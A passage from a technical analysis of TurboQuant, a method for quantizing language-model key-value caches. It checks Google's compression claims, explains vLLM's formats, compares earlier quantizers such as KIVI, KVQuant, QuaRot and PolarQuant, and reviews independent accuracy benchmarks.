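| "exceeding 5×" | Introduction, April 2025 paper | 3.20 | 3-bit MSE version or 2.5 bits |
| "at least 6x" | March 2026 post | 2.67 | 2.5 bits, if this includes the lengths |

The 4.5 figure for LongBench is the easiest to explain. The LongBench tests used 2.5 and 3.5 bits, and the smaller saving, at 3.5 bits, is 16/3.5 = 4.57. This holds only if the 3.5 bits include everything stored. Storing two lengths on top of them reduces the saving to 4.3, and storing four reduces it to exactly 4.

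In the retrieval test, where the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long document, Zandieh and colleagues gave every method a quarter of the full cache. They write in the caption that TurboQuant was compressed more than fourfold. A uniform 4-bit setting would compress the cache only 3.9 times, so they more likely used 3.5 bits. In the introduction, however, they report "perfect" retrieval together with compression by a factor "exceeding 5×". The 3.5-bit setting doesn't reach that factor, so they seem to have combined the accuracy of one setting with the compression of another.

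The post goes further, claiming a saving of "at least 6x" in retrieval tests and saying that TurboQuant quantizes the cache to 3 bits with no loss of accuracy. These claims cannot describe the same setting, because going from 16 bits to 3 saves at most 16/3 = 5.3 times, even if no vector lengths are stored. The sixfold saving is consistent with 2.5 bits, where 16/2.5 = 6.4, but the paper reports "marginal quality degradation" at 2.5 bits. The post lists benchmarks that are not in the paper, so Google may have repeated the retrieval test with fewer bits, but the post gives no bit-width for the sixfold result.

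A 32-bit baseline would not explain the figure well either. Going from 32 bits to 3.125 saves a factor of about 10, which fits "at least" 6 but would be an odd way to describe it. The post uses 32-bit keys as the baseline for its speed comparison, which may have caused some confusion. The trade publication DIGITIMES, for example, wrote that TurboQuant compresses 32-bit data to three bits and cuts memory to roughly one-sixth, although three bits are less than a tenth of 32.

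For a language model served in BF16, the defensible compression ratios are about 5x for uniform 3-bit storage, 4x to 4.6x for the 3.5-bit setting that the paper calls quality-neutral, and 5.3x to 6.4x for the 2.5-bit setting.

### The formats in vLLM

The serving program vLLM offers four formats under the name TurboQuant. The k8v4 format uses 8 bits for keys and 4 for values, k3v4_nc uses 3 for keys and 4 for values, 4bit_nc uses 4 for both, and 3bit_nc uses 3 for both. The "nc" stands for norm correction, the rescaling that removes about half of the bias. It needs no extra storage because the software can compute the scaling factor from the indices.

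Only the 3-bit and 4-bit keys in these formats use TurboQuant's method. According to its documentation, vLLM applies a Hadamard transform to those keys and quantizes them with a Lloyd-Max codebook, but it quantizes the values to evenly spaced levels, with a 16-bit scale and offset per vector. The k8v4 format keeps its 8-bit keys as plain FP8 numbers without rotation, so it stores neither keys nor values the way the paper describes.

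The documentation includes the code that calculates the storage. For one head with 128 coordinates, a 4-bit key takes 64 bytes for its indices and 2 for its length, and a 4-bit value takes 64 bytes plus 4 for its scale and offset. Together they take 134 bytes, compared with 512 in BF16.

| Format | Bytes per key-value pair | Bits per number | Saving in a compressed layer | Saving for all of Llama-3.1-8B |
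|---|---|---|---|---|
| k8v4 | 196 | 6.13 | 2.6× | 2.2× |
| 4bit_nc | 134 | 4.19 | 3.8× | 2.8× |
| k3v4_nc | 118 | 3.69 | 4.3× | 3.1× |
| 3bit_nc | 102 | 3.19 | 5.0× | 3.3× |

The documentation lists savings of 2.6, 3.8, about 3.5 and 4.9 times. The third figure, for k3v4_nc, must be wrong as a comparison of these formats, because k3v4_nc uses fewer bytes than 4bit_nc and cannot save less.

The last column is lower because vLLM leaves the first two and last two layers uncompressed. Khalaf and colleagues think vLLM had to depart from the published method in this way to match the published accuracy. In a model with 32 layers, these four layers account for an eighth of the original cache, so the whole cache could never shrink by more than a factor of 8, however much the other layers were compressed.

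Deeper models lose less this way. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the formulas give ratios of 2.4 for k8v4 and slightly under 3.4 for 4bit_nc. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques (May 2026), reported matching capacity gains of 2.4 times for k8v4 and up to 3.4 for 4bit_nc. For Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, it reported gains of 2.3 to 3.7 times across the four formats, close to the calculated 2.3 to 3.8.

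FP8, the second baseline, doubles capacity in every layer with almost no loss of accuracy. Compared with FP8, 4bit_nc's advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 times on Llama-3.3-70B. The formats with 3-bit keys save more memory but lose considerably more accuracy.

### The fall in memory-chip shares

Shares in memory manufacturers fell in the week of the March 2026 post. Quartz reported drops of nearly 5% for Samsung, 6% for SK Hynix and almost 6% for Kioxia. Kim Joungho, a memory specialist at South Korea's KAIST, argued in The Asia Business Daily's *TurboQuant Not Disruptive Enough to Shake Memory Demand* that the method essentially continues existing quantization techniques and there was no need to overinterpret its impact. The baseline supports some of this caution. NVIDIA calls FP8 the current standard for the cache, and going from 8 bits to 3.125 shrinks the cache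 by a factor of about 2.6 instead of 6.

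## Earlier cache quantizers and how they differ from TurboQuant

In a typical key, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and they make the rounding less accurate for every number that shares a scale with them. KIVI and KVQuant, two methods from early 2024, avoid this by grouping numbers of similar size. QuaRot and Google's PolarQuant rotate the vectors before quantizing them, as TurboQuant does. FP8 gives every number its own exponent but uses 8 bits for each number.

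### Why keys have outlier channels

Liu and colleagues plotted the caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B. A few key channels had very large numbers across tokens, while the value vectors showed no obvious pattern. In *KVQuant*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2024) found similar outlier channels in the keys of LLaMA-7B. The value vectors also had some outlier channels and tokens, but these were less extreme.

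Neither paper explains where the difference comes from. Part of the reason may be that softmax ignores any amount added to all scores. Suppose one key channel is about 20 for every token. A query with 0.5 in that channel then adds about 10 to every score, which changes none of the weights, so training has little reason to remove the large numbers. In a value vector, the same 20 would go straight into the layer's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. (Position encoding, described below, makes the cancellation in keys only approximate.)

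### Grouping keys by channel

Before KIVI, systems such as FlexGen rounded keys and values token by token, usually at 4 bits. This lets the software quantize each new token as it arrives. But it also groups numbers from different channels of a key under one scale, so an outlier channel makes the rounding coarser for the others. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-13B, token-by-token rounding was harmless at 4 bits, but at 2 bits it cut the score on CoQA, a question-answering test, from 66.4 to 52.9.

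KIVI instead groups each key channel across 32 consecutive tokens, so the large numbers share an offset and a scale only with other large numbers. This raises the CoQA score at 2 bits to 63.5 and cuts the error in the attention weights to about a fifth of what grouping by token produces.

Value vectors need to be grouped by token instead. Grouping them by channel made the error in the vectors themselves slightly smaller, but it made the error in the layer's output 14 times larger, and the CoQA score fell to 2.9. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention concentrating on a few tokens. When each token has its own constants, rounding the unimportant tokens cannot affect the important ones.

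Grouping keys by channel complicates decoding, because 32 tokens have to arrive before KIVI can quantize a group. KIVI therefore stores new keys at 16 bits until it has 128, then quantizes them together. It also keeps the 128 most recent value vectors at 16 bits. This 16-bit window also improves accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-13B scored 22.7 without compression, 20.8 with KIVI, and 12.2 with the same 2-bit rounding but no window.

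KIVI leaves generated tokens unquantized only while they are in the window. Zandieh and colleagues omit this limit when they write that KIVI and PolarQuant leave generated tokens unquantized, whereas TurboQuant compresses them too. Their statement may come from the experiments in the PolarQuant paper, which kept generated tokens at 16 bits for every method, including KIVI.

### One large coordinate in KIVI and in TurboQuant

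Suppose a key has one coordinate of 20, and the other 127 behave like normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Its squared length is about 400 + 127 = 527.

With token-by-token rounding at 2 bits and groups of 32, the group containing the 20 runs from about −2.1 to 20. The four allowed values are −2.1, 5.3, 12.6 and 20, so most of the 31 ordinary coordinates round to −2.1 and the rest to 5.3.

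KIVI groups the 20 with the values in the same channel of 31 neighbouring tokens. If these 32 values run from 17.5 to 22, the allowed values are 17.5, 19, 20.5 and 22, so KIVI rounds the 20 to 20.5, a squared error of 0.25. An ordinary channel runs from about −2.1 to 2.1 over 32 tokens, so its allowed values are −2.1, −0.7, 0.7 and 2.1. The mean squared error per ordinary coordinate is about $1.4^2/12 \approx 0.163$. The squared error of the whole key is therefore about 127 × 0.163 + 0.25 ≈ 21.

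TurboQuant stores the key's length, $\sqrt{527} \approx 23$, and rotates the key so that no coordinate stands out. At the key's original scale, each rotated coordinate has a standard deviation of $23/\sqrt{128} \approx 2.03$, and the four centroids of the 2-bit codebook are about ±0.92 and ±3.06. The expected squared error for the whole key is 0.1175 × 527 ≈ 62. After TurboQuant rotates the key back, the coordinate that was 20 becomes about 17.6 on average, because the MSE version shrinks every vector by 12% at this bit-width. Each ordinary coordinate has a typical error of about 0.67, compared with 0.40 in KIVI.

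KIVI's constants bring it to 3 bits per number, though, so 3-bit TurboQuant is the fairer comparison.

| Method | Bits stored per number | Squared error | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit rounding by token, groups of 32 | 3.0 | 172 | 33% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 3.0 | 21 | 4.0% |
| TurboQuant, 2 bits | 2.125 | 62 | 12% |
| TurboQuant, 3 bits | 3.125 | 18 | 3.5% |
| TurboQuant, 32 channels at 4 bits and 96 at 2 | 2.75 | 15 | 2.9% |

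At about 3 bits, KIVI and TurboQuant perform almost equally well on this key. The last row shows the gain from splitting the channels, assuming the large coordinate is among the 32 that get more bits.

The result changes if the 20 occurs in only one token. KIVI then stores it exactly, as the maximum of its group, but the group's scale becomes far too coarse for the 31 neighbouring tokens. That one channel adds about 5 to the squared error of each of their keys. TurboQuant processes every vector separately, so an unusual key doesn't affect its neighbours.

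### Position encoding and calibrated levels

Most open models encode each token's position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It divides the channels of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A quarter turn changes the pair (20, 0) to (0, 20), so the large number moves between the two channels as the position changes.

Some pairs rotate slowly and hardly change over 32 tokens, but in a fast pair both channels swing between −20 and 20. If each channel's values were grouped and quantized to 2 bits, this pair alone would have a squared error of about 24, more than the error for the whole key in the KIVI example.

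Hooper and colleagues avoid this by quantizing keys before applying the position encoding (RoPE) and applying it after dequantization instead, but the GPU then has to reapply RoPE to every stored key at each step.

KVQuant gives each key channel one scale and offset for the entire text, so these constants take almost no space. KVQuant needs them in advance, so Hooper and colleagues calibrate them on 16 samples of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For value vectors, KVQuant computes the constants for each token as it arrives.

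The calibration also determines the spacing of the allowed values. Hooper and colleagues use k-means clustering for this, as TurboQuant does, but they cluster actual cache numbers and give more weight to those where an error would hurt the model's predictions most. TurboQuant's codebook needs no samples, but it cannot account for which numbers matter most.

KVQuant keeps the most extreme 1% of numbers at full precision in a separate list. Each entry takes about 33 bits, including its position, so the list adds an average of 0.33 bits per number across the cache. KVQuant also keeps the first token at 16 bits, because models tend to give it a large attention weight whatever that token is.

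Hooper and colleagues measured how much each step lowered perplexity for LLaMA-7B at 3 bits. Plain rounding gave a perplexity of 10.87. Grouping keys by channel lowered it by 3.82, quantizing them before RoPE by a further 0.82, using unevenly spaced levels by 0.29 and storing outliers separately by 0.19. The final perplexity was 5.75, compared with 5.68 without compression. Grouping keys by channel, which KIVI also does, accounted for about three quarters of the improvement.

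### Rotation followed by ordinary rounding

Rotation was already established when TurboQuant appeared. *DFRot* (2024) traces the technique from QuIP, which applied random rotations to model weights, through QuIP#, which switched to the faster Hadamard transform, to QuaRot. The later SpinQuant and OSTQuant train the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses Hadamard transforms to compress a whole model to 4 bits, including its weights, intermediate results and cache. For value vectors, QuaRot multiplies the transform into the model's weights beforehand, so the model produces rotated vectors directly, and the next weight matrix undoes the rotation. It cannot do the same for keys, because RoPE comes between the weights and the cache. Instead, it applies the same transform to each key and query after RoPE, while the model is running.

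QuaRot then rounds the rotated vector to evenly spaced levels, with one offset and one scale for all 128 coordinates of a head. Ashkboos and colleagues narrow the range by 5%, which makes the most extreme coordinates somewhat less accurate and the rest somewhat more accurate. With the offset and scale stored at 16 bits each, the cache takes 4.25 bits per number. Quantizing the cache needs no calibration, though QuaRot's default method for compressing the weights does.

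TurboQuant's first stage differs from this in only two ways: it stores a length instead of an offset and a scale, which saves an eighth of a bit per coordinate, and its levels are unevenly spaced. How much the uneven spacing helps depends on the bit-width. The largest of 128 normally distributed coordinates is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and evenly spaced levels have to reach that far. At 2 bits, even spacing puts the two middle levels at about ±0.86 standard deviations, although the best positions are ±0.45. The table gives the squared errors as a share of the vector's squared length, without the 5% narrowing.

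| Bits | Evenly spaced levels from minimum to maximum | TurboQuant's codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.0345 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.0095 |

QuaRot's rounding is nearly as accurate as TurboQuant's at 4 bits but has more than twice the error at 2 bits. TurboQuant's fixed codebook therefore improves accuracy mainly below 4 bits.

The newer *Read What Matters* (Bhandari, Gretta and colleagues, 2026) combines rotation with calibration. It applies a Hadamard transform with random signs, then subtracts a calibrated mean from each channel and divides by a calibrated scale. Each number is stored so that its first few bits give a rough reconstruction and further bits refine it. For each query, the GPU reads more bits of the key channels that matter most to that query, and more bits of the value vectors with the largest attention weights. Storing 8 bits and reading 4 on average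 raised perplexity by at most 0.66% on six models. The method reduces memory traffic more than storage, whereas TurboQuant reduces both equally. The paper uses a TurboQuant implementation as a baseline, much as Zandieh and colleagues used KIVI.

### Angles instead of coordinates

Insu Han of KAIST wrote Google's *PolarQuant* paper in February 2025 with Zandieh, Mirrokni and two others. The method also starts with a random rotation, but then converts the coordinates to angles.

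The conversion works in levels. For the four coordinates (3, 4, 5, 12), the first pair has a radius of 5 and an angle of 53.1°, and the second has a radius of 13 and an angle of 67.4°. The next level pairs the two radii as (5, 13), which gives a radius of 13.9 and an angle of 69.0°. The four coordinates have become three angles and one radius. A vector with 128 coordinates becomes 127 angles and one radius after seven levels.

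Because of the rotation, the distribution of the angles is known in advance. First-level angles are spread evenly around the circle. From the second level on, the angles lie between 0° and 90°, since radii are never negative, and the density at level $\ell$ is

$$f_\ell(\psi) \propto \sin^{\,2^{\ell-1}-1}(2\psi).$$

The exponent is 1 at the second level, 3 at the third and 7 at the fourth, so the angles cluster more tightly around 45° at each level. This happens because each radius combines many coordinates, and two such radii are usually about equal.

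In practice, Han and colleagues stop after four levels. They use 4 bits for each first-level angle and 2 bits for the others, and they store the remaining radii at 16 bits. A block of 16 coordinates then takes

$$8\times 4 + 4\times 2 + 2\times 2 + 1\times 2 + 16 = 62 \text{ bits},$$

or 3.875 bits per number. This compresses the cache 4.13 times, slightly less than the "over ×4.2" in the abstract. The radii alone take 1 bit per number, as much as the offsets and scales in KIVI. PolarQuant therefore doesn't eliminate the overhead of stored constants at this setting, although the radius does carry information about the vector.

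Han and colleagues either compute a new codebook for each prompt, by running k-means on its angles, or compute one in advance and use it everywhere. Computing a new codebook for each prompt adds a noticeable delay during prefill and gained only 0.08 points on LongBench, so the precomputed codebook seems the better choice.

A rough calculation shows why coordinates are the better choice. An angle that is wrong by $\delta$ radians moves its part of the vector by about $\delta$ times that part's length, so the vector's relative squared error is about the sum of the mean squared angle errors at the four levels. With the best codebook for each level, these errors are about 0.013, 0.010, 0.006 and 0.003, for a total of 0.032. The 3-bit MSE version of TurboQuant has nearly the same error, 0.0345, but uses 3.125 bits per number, compared with 3.875 for the angle-based method.

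### What Google's post calls PolarQuant

In the March 2026 post, Zandieh and colleagues call the first stage of TurboQuant "the PolarQuant method". This is misleading because the first stage described in the TurboQuant paper finds the nearest centroid for each rotated coordinate, without computing angles or radii for pairs of coordinates. PolarQuant also appears in the paper as a competing method.

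The post is inconsistent on this point. Its summary of the first stage describes a random rotation and a standard quantizer for "each part of the vector individually", which matches the paper. But a later passage explains PolarQuant with polar coordinates, as if TurboQuant worked this way. Both methods use a random rotation and a codebook based on a known distribution, and "PolarQuant" in the post may refer to these shared features.

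Help Net Security's news article *Google’s TurboQuant cuts AI memory use without losing accuracy* (2026) repeats this description, presenting PolarQuant as TurboQuant's primary compression step. A developer who followed it would build a different quantizer from the one Theorem 1 covers.

The other *PolarQuant* paper, also from February 2025, compresses only keys. It converts each pair of channels to one radius and one angle, without further levels. The stored radius and angle have only finitely many combinations, so the GPU can look up each pair's contribution to a score in a table.

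### FP8 as a cache format

FP8 is the simplest of these methods, and a lot of newer hardware supports it directly. Kübler and colleagues tested the e4m3 variant, which has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three bits for the binary digits after the leading 1. The exponent sets the spacing between neighbouring values, which is 0.125 for numbers from 1 to 2 but 2 for numbers from 16 to 32. Rounding changes a number by at most a sixteenth of its size, unless the number is very close to zero or too large for the format.

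An outlier therefore doesn't make the other coordinates less accurate. In the example key, FP8 would store the 20 exactly and round an ordinary coordinate of 1.1 to 1.125. The total squared error would be about 0.09, or 0.00017 of the squared length, which is less than a fiftieth of 4-bit TurboQuant's error.

Eight-bit integer formats have evenly spaced levels and need scales to set the spacing. nm-vllm's *FP8 E5M2 KV Cache*, an older documentation page, notes that these scales take extra memory. FP8 can also use a scale, to keep numbers within its range, but a single scale can cover a very large set of numbers. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes a setting with one scale for each query, key or value tensor. Kübler and colleagues set all scales to 1 and lost little accuracy in most tests. Operators can also calibrate a separate scale for each attention head.

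The most serious problem they found was in the arithmetic, not the storage. H100 GPUs lost precision when adding up products over a long context, and accuracy on a 128,000-token retrieval test fell from 91% to 13%. Adding up the products in two stages brought accuracy back to 89% with the same 8-bit cache.

### Keeping every token or dropping some

SnapKV and PyramidKV, two other methods that Zandieh and colleagues compare with TurboQuant, shrink the cache by dropping tokens. To reach a quarter of the original size, they keep about a quarter of the tokens at 16 bits and delete the rest, whereas a quantizer keeps every token at about 4 bits. Dropping tokens also saves computation, because the model has fewer keys to score. But these methods must predict which tokens the model will need later. If a user asks about a sentence whose tokens are gone, the model cannot recover it from the cache,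 while a quantized cache still contains an approximate version. The two approaches can be combined by quantizing the tokens that remain.

### The methods compared

The table shows each method at a setting from its own paper or documentation. The bit counts include stored constants. For KIVI and KVQuant, they also include the uncompressed parts at a length of 32,000 tokens, as Hooper and colleagues estimated them. The counts for QuaRot and TurboQuant assume 16-bit constants and heads with 128 coordinates. The last row gives a range because it is unclear whether Google's figures include the stored lengths.

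| Method | Numbers that share constants | Calibration for the cache | Parts at 16 bits | Bits per number | Treatment of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI, 2 bits | Keys: one channel over 32 tokens. Values: 32 channels of one token | None | Up to 128 recent tokens | 3.05 | Separate groups for each key channel |
| KVQuant, 3 bits | Keys: one channel over all tokens. Values: one token | 16 text samples | First token and 1% of numbers | 3.33 | Separate list at full precision |
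| QuaRot, 4 bits | One head's vector | None | None | 4.25 | Rotation |
| Google's PolarQuant | 16 rotated coordinates, with one radius | Codebook from sample angles or the user's prompt | Generated tokens, in the paper's LongBench tests | 3.875 for the prompt | Rotation |
| FP8 | A whole tensor or one head | Optional | None, unless the operator exempts some layers | 8 | A separate exponent for each number |
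| TurboQuant, 3-bit MSE version | One head's vector, with one length | None | None | 3.125 | Rotation |
| TurboQuant, 2.5 and 3.5 bits | Each of two channel groups in a vector | Unclear, as the paper gives no rule for choosing channels | None | 2.5 to 3 and 3.5 to 4 | More bits for outlier channels, then rotation |

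## Accuracy in Google's tests and in independent ones

In Google's own tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored the same with a 3.5-bit TurboQuant cache as with an uncompressed one. Most of those tests have short answers. In independent tests with longer outputs or harder retrieval, models usually lost a little accuracy at 4 bits and a lot at 3 bits. However, most of the independent testers changed the method, partly because the paper leaves out details they needed.

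### Finding one sentence in a long text

Zandieh and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, they hid one sentence at different positions in texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to retrieve it. Each method had to compress the cache to a quarter of its normal size. TurboQuant scored 0.997, the same as the uncompressed cache. TurboQuant and PolarQuant both did better than KIVI, and better than SnapKV and PyramidKV, which drop tokens.

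Zandieh and colleagues point out that the two best methods are the ones with theoretical guarantees. The test can't show that the guarantees are the reason, because the methods differ in many other ways. The test is also easy. The uncompressed model scores close to 1, so the results reveal little about how well a method would keep its accuracy on a harder test. In Ann and colleagues' version, described earlier, the same model lost some accuracy with TurboQuant.

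In the March 2026 post, Zandieh and colleagues make a broader claim, that TurboQuant achieves "perfect downstream results across all benchmarks" in needle tests. They also list three other collections of long-text tasks, ZeroSCROLLS, RULER and L-Eval, but give no scores for them, so readers can't check the claim against them.

### LongBench

LongBench includes question answering over one or several documents, summarization, few-shot tasks (where the prompt includes solved examples), synthetic tasks such as counting passages, and code completion. Zandieh and colleagues used LongBench-E, a subset with a more even spread of text lengths. The table gives their scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the highest average on the left.

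| Task | KIVI, 5 bits | Uncompressed, 16 bits | TurboQuant, 3.5 bits | PolarQuant, 3.9 bits | TurboQuant, 2.5 bits | KIVI, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 45.04 | 45.29 | 45.01 | 45.18 | 44.16 | 43.38 |
| Several documents | 45.70 | 45.16 | 45.31 | 44.48 | 44.96 | 37.99 |
| Summaries | 26.47 | 26.55 | 26.00 | 26.23 | 24.80 | 27.16 |
| Few-shot | 68.57 | 68.38 | 68.63 | 68.25 | 68.01 | 68.38 |
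| Synthetic | 59.55 | 59.54 | 59.95 | 60.07 | 59.65 | 59.50 |
| Code | 46.41 | 46.28 | 46.17 | 45.24 | 45.76 | 44.68 |
| Average | 50.16 | 50.06 | 50.06 | 49.78 | 49.44 | 48.50 |

KIVI at 5 bits has the highest average, 0.10 points above both the uncompressed cache and 3.5-bit TurboQuant. There is no reason to think rounding the cache improves a model, so this lead is probably noise. The exact tie between TurboQuant and the uncompressed cache is also partly luck. TurboQuant scored 0.55 points lower on summaries and 0.28 lower on single documents, but 0.41 higher on synthetic tasks and 0.25 higher on few-shot tasks.

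The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs. In Ann and colleagues' experiments on the same benchmark, TurboQuant's average had a standard deviation of 0.20 across random seeds. If the variation here was similar, the three highest averages are indistinguishable, and PolarQuant's may belong with them. The table does show that TurboQuant reached this level with 3.5 bits, where KIVI used 5.

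At the lower settings, TurboQuant's average is 0.94 points above KIVI's. Most of KIVI's shortfall comes from the questions about several documents, where it lost 7.2 points. Those questions make up 2 of the 13 datasets behind the average but account for about 70% of KIVI's total loss. Su and colleagues saw no such drop when they tested KIVI on one of these two datasets with 2-bit indices, which comes to the same 3 bits in total. With Llama-3.1-8B, KIVI scored 14.66, compared with 13.76 for the uncompressed cache.

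TurboQuant compressed newly generated tokens immediately, whereas KIVI keeps up to 128 recent tokens at 16 bits, so in this respect TurboQuant had the harder task. The difference rarely matters on LongBench, because most answers are a phrase, a label or a line of code. It may matter for summaries, which are the longest outputs. TurboQuant lost 1.75 points on them at 2.5 bits, its largest loss in any category, while KIVI at 3 bits scored slightly above the uncompressed cache.

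Zandieh and colleagues also tested a model they call Ministral-7B-Instruct, whose average score fell from 49.89 to 49.62 at 2.5 bits. They write that TurboQuant outperforms the other methods on both models, but their table includes no other method for this model. Its developer, Mistral AI, has released a Mistral 7B and a Ministral 8B, so it is unclear which one they tested.

The newsletter *The Weekly Kaitchup* (March 2026) criticizes the models and baselines as old and the tasks as relatively simple. These tasks can show that a model still finds information in its prompt, but not whether it remains as capable overall. Llama-3.1-8B came out in July 2024, nine months before the paper appeared. The comparison also omits newer methods, including many from the NeurIPS conference of December 2025.

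### Independent runs of LongBench

Several groups have since run TurboQuant on LongBench. They used different sets of tasks and versions of the models, so only the accuracy losses can be compared, and only roughly.

| Test | Model | Setting | Uncompressed | TurboQuant | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zandieh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.5 bits | 50.06 | 50.06 | 0.00 |
| Zandieh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.5 bits | 50.06 | 49.44 | 0.62 |
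| Khalaf and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 bits, with four channels of each key at 16 bits | 50.0 | 49.7 | 0.3 |
| Ann and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Keys at 3.5 bits, values at 2 | 44.15 | 43.20 | 0.95 |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 bits | 41.70 | 40.03 | 1.67 |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 bits | 49.56 | 47.56 | 2.00 |

The third row comes closest to Google's result at 3.5 bits, and it required the change to the outlier treatment described earlier. Khalaf and colleagues saw a loss of about 7 points with a fixed channel split, which means that the published description isn't enough to reproduce Google's figure. The figure could still be right, since Google may have chosen the channels differently.

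Su and colleagues used TurboQuant+ without the QJL correction, and their scores fell about three times as much at 2.5 bits as Google's did. With Llama, scores fell by about 3 points on each of the two summary datasets and on code completion. With Qwen3-8B, summary scores fell less, but the score for finding the right passage dropped from 95.81 to 88.92. TurboQuant+ scored 0.19 points higher than KIVI on Llama and 0.39 points lower on Qwen. Neither result matches the lead of almost a full point over KIVI in Google's tests, though TurboQuant+ still used fewer bits than KIVI.

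Gao, Gou and colleagues compared TurboQuant's cache accuracy with that of RaBitQ, the earlier quantizer some of them developed, in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (2026). They report that RaBitQ was clearly more accurate at 2.5 bits and about as accurate at 3.5. The developers of a rival method have an interest in this result, but it agrees with the other tests, in which TurboQuant performs well at 3.5 bits and noticeably worse at 2.5.

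Perplexity is a finer measure than task scores because every token of a text contributes to it. *RateQuant* used TurboQuant with the same bit-width for every attention head as a baseline, and reports its average perplexity on Qwen3-8B as 9.95 at 4 bits, 10.01 at 3.5, 10.92 at 3 and 11.82 at 2.5. The paper's other figures imply an uncompressed perplexity of about 9.53, so compression raised perplexity by 4% to 5% at 3.5 and 4 bits, and by about 15% at 3.

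### Retrieval among similar items

In the needle test, the model must find a sentence that stands out from the surrounding text, so the token it needs usually scores far above the rest. Retrieval is harder when the text contains many items that resemble the right one, because their scores are close together and small rounding errors can put the wrong token ahead.

RULER has 13 synthetic tasks, which include both kinds. Khalaf and colleagues ran 100 examples of each task at every context length, using the same modified TurboQuant that had nearly matched the uncompressed cache on LongBench. The last two columns show results for the hardest retrieval task, in which the text consists of pairs of random identifiers and the model is given one identifier and must return the other in its pair.

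| Context length | Average, uncompressed | Average, TurboQuant | Identifier task, uncompressed | Identifier task, TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 88.3 | 85.7 | 99 | 89 |
| 64,000 | 86.4 | 81.8 | 97 | 64 |
| 96,000 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 95 | 32 |

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Google used. On the three tasks with a single needle, TurboQuant never scored below 98, even at 96,000 tokens. Google's perfect needle result is therefore quite believable, even alongside a large loss on other retrieval tasks at the same length. The identifier task alone accounts for about three fifths of the average loss at 96,000 tokens. At that length, the score on ordinary questions about a paragraph hidden among others also fell from 86 to 72.9.

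The growing loss fits the earlier calculation that some irrelevant token is more likely to get a large upward error in a longer text. A larger model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, lost less accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 94.4 to 92.8, and its score on the identifier task stayed at 98.

The comparison doesn't test Google's exact 3.5-bit setting, and Khalaf and colleagues were promoting their own method. But they had replaced the version of TurboQuant that did badly on LongBench with a better one, which suggests they weren't trying to make TurboQuant look weak.

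### Why long outputs expose errors

A compressed cache has few opportunities to cause errors in a test with short answers. *Some Thoughts on the TurboQuant Buzz on Social Media* (2026), a commentary written just after Google's post, notes that LongBench is easy in this respect because the prompt is processed with the uncompressed cache. During this stage, called prefill, software can compute attention with the original keys and values and compress them afterwards. The same computation produces the first token of the answer, so that token contains no quantization error. The compressed cache affects only later tokens, and an answer that is a single label may have hardly any.

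(This depends on the software. A server that splits a long prompt into chunks may read the compressed keys of the first chunk while it processes the second, in which case the errors start earlier.)

In a long output, the model reads the compressed cache thousands of times, and compression errors feed back into the cache. A slightly wrong attention output changes the keys and values that the following layers compute for the new token. Quantizing these adds a second error, and the model reads the result when it generates every later token. The accumulated error may eventually be large enough to change which token the model picks, and the text then continues differently.

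A changed word often does no harm, since a correct solution can be phrased in many ways. But a wrong digit or a dropped minus sign can make everything after it wrong. Suppose a compressed cache caused one error that ruins the answer in every 100,000 generated tokens. A 50-token answer would then fail 0.05% of the time, too rarely for any benchmark to detect. A 20,000-token chain of reasoning would fail 18% of the time, and a model that normally solves 85% of the problems would score about 15 points lower.

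This calculation is simplified. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, and slips are more likely at difficult steps than at easy ones. Results also depend on how strictly a benchmark scores the output. LongBench gives partial credit to a summary that shares many words with the reference, whereas a mathematics answer with one wrong digit scores zero.

### The vLLM study

The most thorough independent test comes from Kurtić and two colleagues at Red Hat AI, which helps develop vLLM. They published it on the vLLM blog in May 2026, arguing that most earlier results came from small models and short texts, which put little strain on the cache. They compared vLLM's four TurboQuant formats with BF16 and FP8 on four models with 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters.

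For retrieval, they used OpenAI's MRCR test, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them. This is closer to RULER's identifier task than to a single-needle test. They ran each test five times and combined the scores at different lengths into one figure, the area under the curve. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, with conversations of up to 256,000 tokens.

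| Format | Bits for keys | Bits for values | Score | Change from BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 16 | 45.8% | |
| FP8 | 8 | 8 | 43.1% | −2.7 |
| k8v4 | 8 | 4 | 43.0% | −2.8 |
| 4bit_nc | 4 | 4 | 42.3% | −3.5 |
| k3v4_nc | 3 | 4 | 33.5% | −12.3 |
| 3bit_nc | 3 | 3 | 31.2% | −14.6 |

The first three scores lie within a standard deviation of one another, according to Kurtić and colleagues, and 4bit_nc is less than a point behind FP8. The score then falls sharply, by 8.8 points, from 4bit_nc to k3v4_nc, which differs only in using 3 bits instead of 4 for the keys. Removing a bit from the values as well lowers the score by another 2.3 points. AMD's engineers also found keys more sensitive than values in their own tests, and AMD recommends 4 bits for both as the default.

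According to the earlier formulas, storing the keys at 3 bits instead of 4 nearly doubles the random error in each attention score. Softmax then exponentiates the score, including its error.

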